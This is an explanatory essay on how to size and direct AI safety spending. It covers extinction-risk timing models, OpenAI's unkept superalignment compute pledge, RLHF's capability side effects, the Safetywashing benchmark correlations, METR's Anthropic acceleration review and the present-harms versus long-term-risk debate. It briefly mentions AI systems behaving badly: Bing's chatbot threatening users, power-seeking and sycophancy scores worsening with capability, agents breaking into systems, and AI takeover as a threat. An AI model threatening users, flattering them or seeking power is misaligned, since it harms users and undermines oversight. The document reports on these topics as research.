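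AI companies would probably spend too little on safety even if everyone knew the right amount. A company that slows down to do more safety work bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit and its rivals may not slow down. Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. One of his suggestions is to tax AI chips to fund safety research.

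### The case for building AI sooner

Spending money and time on safety can delay the benefits of advanced AI. If it cures diseases and makes people much richer, some of those who die during a delay would otherwise have lived. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, journal article 2024) examines how much risk of extinction such benefits could justify.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and that people can stop at any time and keep the income they have reached. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

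yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. The left side is then 6%, which is below the 10% on the right side, so people should start. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (economists call this log utility), people should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer but would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, as in the functions economists use more often, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have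 run a 4% risk. With a yearly risk of 2%, the left side is 12% and they should never start, under either assumption about wellbeing.

In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the technology. If wellbeing has a ceiling, faster growth alone justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they can be weighed directly against the chance of dying early. The strongest case for speed therefore depends on medical advances, and on the assumption that cures would arrive much later without advanced AI.

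Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* and showed that allowing for economic growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who wait still get richer. Jones acknowledges another limit of his models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

The models also cannot determine whose attitude to risk should count. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Poor people may also have reason to accept more risk than rich people, because an extra thousand dollars improves their lives more.

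#### Bostrom's timing model

Twelve years after *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom set out a case for moving fairly quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. If people now alive can expect another 40 years on average, and successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400, then launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as:

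(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any risk below 97%. With a more modest gain of 20 years the limit is 33%.

Few people face a choice between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting costs lives, because about 2.5% of people die each year in his model. It pays to wait as long as another year of research lowers the risk by enough to make up for those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for its basic version:

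| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's paper also gives a strong reason to spend on safety, though people often read it as an argument for capabilities. If the risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%. If more money and staff could raise that rate to 50% a year, the best plan would be to launch after 3.9 years at a risk of about 3%. The benefits would then arrive more than five years sooner, with much less risk. Bostrom treats the rate as given, so he does not say what it would cost to raise it.

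In more elaborate versions of the model, giving less weight to later years of life generally lengthens the wait, unless life after superintelligence is much better than life now. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, and then to slow as they run out of tractable problems. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or to the military, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

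In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom fiercely criticises Bostrom's paper. He objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number who might live in future. He also thinks the calculation misrepresents what living people want. In his view, most of them would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

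In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. One participant in the online discussion of the paper defends this as a way of studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time, and adds that concern for one's children favours waiting, while concern for one's parents favours haste. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that the 97% limit should not guide policy.

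The limit looks doubtful even for existing people. Bostrom notes that the "risk" in his formula can also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies at launch. By the formula, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would be 42 years (3% of 1,400) instead of 40. Almost everyone would reject that, so average life expectancy cannot be all that matters.

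### Shares that people have proposed or promised

The best-known proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who wrote in *Science* in 2024 that large technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The fraction is better understood as a judgement that safety and capabilities work should be of comparable size, since Bengio and colleagues did not derive it from a model like Jones's. By their estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, so the field was far from that balance.

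Paper counts are an imperfect measure of effort because they exclude unpublished work inside companies and treat a paper that took a weekend the same as one that used thousands of chips. Even so, raising safety's share from about 2% to a third would be a roughly sixteenfold increase.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period. The pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total compute then grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

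OpenAI's safety team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to six people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the pledge, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

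Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, because the team then lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions but later said it was still keeping the commitment, which it took to cover safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", but it also called the new team the company's main bet on basic research. Outsiders cannot check either version without a published method of counting.

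More recent commitments mostly avoid the difficulty by naming a sum instead of a share. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to Britain's Alignment Project is easy to verify, but it does not show how the company divides its own chips and staff between safety and capabilities. The British budgets allow an estimate of the share. The AI Security Institute's regular funding is about 14% of what it and UK Research and Innovation together spend on AI, or about 19% if the increase announced in October 2026 lasts four years. Both figures are approximate because UK Research and Innovation's budget may include some safety work.

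A target expressed as a share has weaknesses even when someone can check it. A company can meet it by relabelling product work as safety, and the right share depends on the resources each kind of work needs. Many safety experiments need far fewer chips than training a leading model, so a laboratory could reasonably give safety a third of its researchers and a much smaller part of its computing power. A fixed share still helps protect safety work from commercial pressure. The OpenAI team had to compete with products for chips every quarter, and it usually lost.

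In the 2023 round of the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, about 70% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it then had, up from 49% in 2016. The survey did not ask what share safety should get, so the answers support an increase but not any particular share.

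## When safety research speeds up capabilities, and the reverse

Work on either AI safety or capabilities often advances the other, even though a budget that divides money between them treats them as separate activities. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and safety researchers can study failures in a more capable model that a weaker one never produces. The capability side effect of a piece of safety research is how much it also makes AI systems more capable. If this side effect is large enough, the research can do more harm than good.

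### Choosing which technologies come first

Bostrom proposed a policy for such cases in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, so he recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In his example, defences against hostile nanotechnology should be in place before many countries can use it as a weapon. This policy is now usually called differential technology development.

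Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the same reasoning to research in 2012, arguing that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capabilities. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this idea into a principle for science funders. They distinguished technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that bring similar benefits with less danger. In AI, the first could be a monitor that watches an agent's actions, the second could be software that resists AI-driven break-ins, and the third could be a narrow drug-design model used in place of a general agent.

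Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that he feared both the new technologies and the concentrated power that a government or company might gain by controlling them. He proposed defensive acceleration, a broad programme of research on defences that need no central controller.

*Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), builds on these ideas. It argues that the order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive, because many serve both attack and defence. In cyber security, defenders can quickly use the same skills as attackers, so speeding up defence may be enough. In biology, a pandemic can spread faster than people can install air-cleaning equipment or make vaccines, so IFP also wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders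 and customers. The paper criticises the original form of differential technology development for considering only risks. A few achievable medical technologies, such as better vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year, so slowing progress in general also leads to preventable deaths.

For a safety project with a capability side effect, the condition for doing more good than harm is roughly:

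fall in risk from the project > years by which it brings advanced AI forward × fall in risk from one more year of preparation

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a year of preparation removes a tenth of it, or 2 percentage points. A week of preparation then lowers the risk by about 0.04 points, so a project that brings advanced AI forward by a week must lower it by more than that to make up for the lost week. If a year of preparation would remove half the risk, the project must lower it by more than about 0.2 points. This calculation leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner, which would count in the project's favour.

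Both sides of the comparison should include only effects that would not have happened anyway. If another laboratory would have published the same method six months later, the project brought the safety gain and the side effect forward by six months at most. The timing of the lost week also matters. If safety research goes fastest once a finished system exists, as Bostrom expects, losing a week then sets it back more than losing a week ten years earlier.

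Hardly anyone measures these quantities for real projects. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research. One project it suggests is to train a model in defensive cyber skills, then measure how much the training helped defenders and how much it helped attackers. It is hard to tell whether the attacking skills are absent or only hidden, and because anyone can download and modify the company's models, an attacker could retrain one to bring hidden skills back.

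### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute over a capability side effect concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly as alignment work and companies later used to make chatbots. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

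chance that people prefer A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time. The developers then train the first model to produce answers with high scores. This lets them teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily specify. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements.

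Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, meant it as a first step toward handling tasks that people can't judge unaided, for example by having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge. But the first step turned out to be commercially useful. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, published in 2022, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

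Christiano defended RLHF research in 2023, arguing that it is hard to make progress on the harder alignment problems before solving the basic ones, and that people learn more from building a system and watching it fail than from predicting its failures. He thought the commercial side effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

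His main critic in the discussion that followed thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. He pointed out that between the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, the only other leading company to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

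Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it had a free, convenient chat window and a better underlying model. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023 and seemed to have been trained without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks. If RLHF accounts for half of the critic's estimate, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. In the example above, where a week of preparation is worth 0.04 points, that would raise the risk by 0.15–0.3 points, compared with about 0.02 for Christiano's estimate of a few days. Neither of them estimated how much RLHF had lowered the risk, so the condition can't settle their disagreement.

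If others would have developed RLHF anyway, then developing it early did less good as well as less harm. Christiano answered that starting early let researchers move on to the next problem sooner. But he conceded that he had expected methods such as debate to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Most of the follow-up work had to wait for larger models, so the early start helped less than he had hoped. This seems a stronger objection to the early work than any estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment.

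### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common measures of safety differ from measures of general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as progress on safety. If larger models automatically get higher scores on a safety test, a company can report "safer" models without doing any safety work.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most:

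capability score = weight 1 × result on test 1 + … + weight 12 × result on test 12

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They made a second comparison with training computing power for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

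| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
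| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Prejudice when the facts are unclear | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

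The capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top five rows behave like ordinary capability tests. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether a model gives answers that people like, which is what RLHF trains for, and people like competent answers. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves.

Ren and colleagues give a clear example from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Yet on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated only because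 it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

The results help funders judge safety claims, but they don't show that research on the top rows is worthless. The correlations are calculated across different models, while a funder usually wants to know what a technique does to one model. A technique could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness and capability rise together across the industry. Companies that train larger models may also spend more on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if size itself had no effect on safety scores. And a low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety well, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

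The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models, many from the same families. The usual approximation gives Discrim-Eval's 33% a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 64%, so the test might be as closely tied to capability as Chatbot Arena is. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and the relationships may have changed since.

*Safetywashing* describes the correlations with capabilities for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as "low" because they are below 40%, but they are strongly negative, meaning that the more capable models in the sample behaved worse on both tests. If that pattern holds in newer models, ordinary progress won't fix these problems, so safety funding is better spent on them than on problems that larger models solve by themselves.

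### Safety work at companies that build frontier models

Christiano thought safety-minded researchers could be criticised more strongly for helping to train large language models at all than for their work on RLHF. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Anthropic deliberately continued to build such models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that transformative AI might arrive within a decade, that it expected some dangerous behaviour to appear only in highly capable models, and that methods which worked on small models might fail on large ones. It concluded that safety researchers needed access to the most advanced models, which few organisations could afford to build.

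*The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, acknowledges that this strategy relies heavily on capabilities research. If the company fails to get enough computing power, botches a major training run or misses an important new technique, its safety work suffers too. But this reasoning can justify almost any capabilities project at a company that cares about safety, because the company needs a better model to stay at the frontier each time a rival improves.

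Researchers can sometimes study frontier models without building them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' models, and outside groups have worked inside the companies. But they need the companies' permission, and developers can run experiments during training that outsiders can't.

The company also hoped to influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes this as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful company shows that caution can pay. He concludes in the essay, written in September, that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that protection can keep up. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticises the proposal as inadequate, noting that by Amodei's own account researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens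 inside their models.

Critics say that a safety-minded company speeds up the race it wants to make safer by attracting investment, training staff who may leave for rivals, and releasing products that competitors then try to beat. The obvious example is ChatGPT, from OpenAI, which also began with a mission to make AI safe. Defenders reply that other companies would have built similar models soon afterwards and with less care. Nobody can observe what would have happened without these companies, so the two sides mostly disagree about how replaceable the companies are.

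A delay can also make later progress more sudden. Suppose companies stop training larger models for three years while chips keep getting cheaper. The first to resume could make three years' worth of progress in a few months, leaving researchers little time to study the intermediate models. Christiano would therefore rather see transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because the higher figure leaves less room for a sudden tenfold increase in spending. This argument is weaker against a pause that also limits chips or experiments, since less progress builds up. It is also weaker if governments use the delay to pass laws they would otherwise have passed too late.

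#### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best public evidence on the pace of progress at a frontier company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

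The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, somewhat like the capability score in *Safetywashing*. It gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. Still, the result was higher than some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

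Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the growth and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if experiments and labour matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out faster when progress is faster, she raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

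*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster would also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Doubling that pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. On this basis, he estimates that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, limits on computing power for research would slow progress more than METR's figure implies.

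Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for preparations that don't speed up with it. If capabilities advance twice as fast as before, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after what used to be four years of progress. Safety researchers can use the same AI tools as capabilities researchers, but legislatures and courts can't easily double their pace.

The assessment also showed how much outsiders depend on the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. A detailed safety report may thus have a capability side effect too, by teaching rivals how to build better models. That risk is also a convenient reason for secrecy, because the same information is commercially valuable.

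Anthropic's public statements were less alarming than its private ones. Its safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

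METR had also planned to check how Anthropic, a company founded for the sake of safety research, divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

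## Present harms and long-term risks

Funders with money set aside for safety must still choose which dangers it should address. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or harm to children. Long-term risks are harms that may come from more capable systems, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. "Long-term" here refers to how large and lasting the harm would be, and that harm could come within a few years.

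Present harms and long-term risks became competing causes in public debate in 2023. In May, many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

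### The case for putting present harms first

The editors thought that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the arguments for regulating them. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes their comparison of the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Three months earlier, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, had criticised a call for a pause in AI development on similar grounds. They wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Regulators can act on such harms at once, because there are victims who can testify and a company that made the decision.

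The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do almost any mental task a person can. They trace this ambition to the eugenics movement through seven ideologies that they call the TESCREAL bundle, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their paper, in which they also argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a product that is supposed to do everything. An engineer can test a lift, for example, because she knows what load it must carry. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a defined purpose. They add that companies pursuing AGI can pose as guardians of humanity's future while escaping responsibility for what their products do now.

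In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the TESCREAL label explains anything about Silicon Valley. Even if it does, an idea's history is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The argument that general-purpose systems are hard to test is much stronger, but it is also a reason to worry about more capable systems, which would be even harder to test.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) points out that a pandemic was still under way when people signed the statement on extinction, and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It argues that if the signatories really believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres. Britain's House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated. It did not rule out a catastrophe,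 but it did not want these fears to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this view and faults both sides for overlooking poorer countries such as Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage before large language models existed.

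The best argument for prioritising present harms concerns tractability, one of the factors in the formula for the value of the next dollar. A funder can check whether an audit made a hiring system less biased, but she may never learn whether a grant made extinction less likely.

### The case from scale

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies to the *Nature* editors that, in risk management, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. The *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price treats as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everybody. By that standard, a critic who dismisses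 the danger needs to be at least 99.99999% sure of being right.

One objection to Price's rule is that it would forbid almost any new technology, since people can imagine a very unlikely disaster for each one. Price replies that estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. His rule is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't help funders divide a budget, which requires knowing how much a grant would lower the risk and whose lives to count.

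#### Counting future people

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a strong form of it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which effects on the far future outweigh everything else in the most important decisions. They took 10^24 as their main estimate of the number of future lives. They also supposed that AI poses at least a 0.1% risk of ending humanity's future and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. There are 10 million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 saves a trillion lives in expectation:

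0.1% × 1% × 10^24 ÷ 10 million = 10^12

Even with a far more cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives, $100 saves 100 of them. The future is so large in this calculation that errors in the other guesses hardly matter. This alarms critics, because the same arithmetic could justify almost any sacrifice. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns that a dogmatic longtermist would give up the wellbeing of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction.

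#### Counting only people now alive

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley accept this objection for governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they argue that a democracy can't base its policy on an argument that demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also argue that it doesn't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis for living citizens, of the kind Charles Jones applied to AI, already justifies much more spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

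The two arguments can lead to different grants. The table below still uses the guess that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, but counts only the 8 billion people now alive. It assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live and that the catastrophe would otherwise come soon.

| Risk that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
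|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 | $313 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 | $31 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 | $3 |

Coefficient Giving's limit for health grants is about $100 per year of healthy life. By that standard, a donor who counts only living people should prefer a good health charity in the first row and AI safety in the other two. But on Jones's curve, $1 billion removes only about a thousandth as much of the risk, which raises the middle row's cost to around $31,000 per year of life. That is far too expensive for a global health donor but cheap for a government that values a year of an American's life at $250,000, as Jones does. A strong longtermist would fund AI safety in every case.

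Similar figures for present harms are hard to produce, because the harm done when a biased system wrongly refuses someone a job or loan is hard to convert into years of life. A funder who compares the two causes by cost per life saved will therefore tend to undervalue much of what Gebru and her colleagues care about.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People on the two sides often use the same words for different things. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite a career guide that defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. They replace the two terms with four scales. The table shows where two projects fall on these scales.

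| Scale | Redwood Research's work on controlling AI systems | The OpenAI Foundation's research on young people |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: current systems or much more advanced ones | Mainly more advanced ones, though Redwood also analysed a break-in by agents in 2026 | AI products that children already use |
| Impacts: immediate or far in the future | Both, from damage during a single task to a permanent loss of control | Both, from this year's schoolwork to the child's adult life |
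| Certainty: well understood or speculative | Agents have already broken into systems, but an AI takeover is speculative | Children clearly use AI, but the effects on their development are uncertain |
| Extremity: harms of any size or only the largest | Up to the whole of humanity | Very many children, mostly with harms short of death |

The Redwood and Foundation projects differ clearly only in capabilities and extremity, although most people would call Redwood's long-term and the Foundation's near-term. Both have early and late effects, and both include questions that nobody can answer yet.

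Confusing the scales has led people to rebut claims their opponents did not make. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni rejected Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, expressed the same doubt when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is less apt now that researchers can study deception in models that companies sell.

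Capabilities and impacts both concern time, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives for choosing a problem. These two motives often conflict, because the largest possible harms are usually among the least understood. Values matter as well, since someone who thinks society should help the worst-off first will choose work on fairness regardless of how it rates on these four dimensions.

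The scales also make it easier to see work that is overlooked when research is divided into present harms and long-term risks, such as studies of the lasting effects of current systems. Biased decisions made today could entrench inequalities for generations, and products that collect large amounts of personal data may permanently change people's expectations of privacy.

### Testing the claim of distraction

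Talk of extinction harms people who suffer now only if it leaves less concern, money or political time for their problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that it does so into steps and questions each one. As a simpler explanation for investment in AI, it suggests that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the growth of AI then made people more afraid. More investment also need not draw effort away from present harms, because companies have reason to address them when their brands suffer. But executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms.

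Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect public concern. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

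Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

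| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
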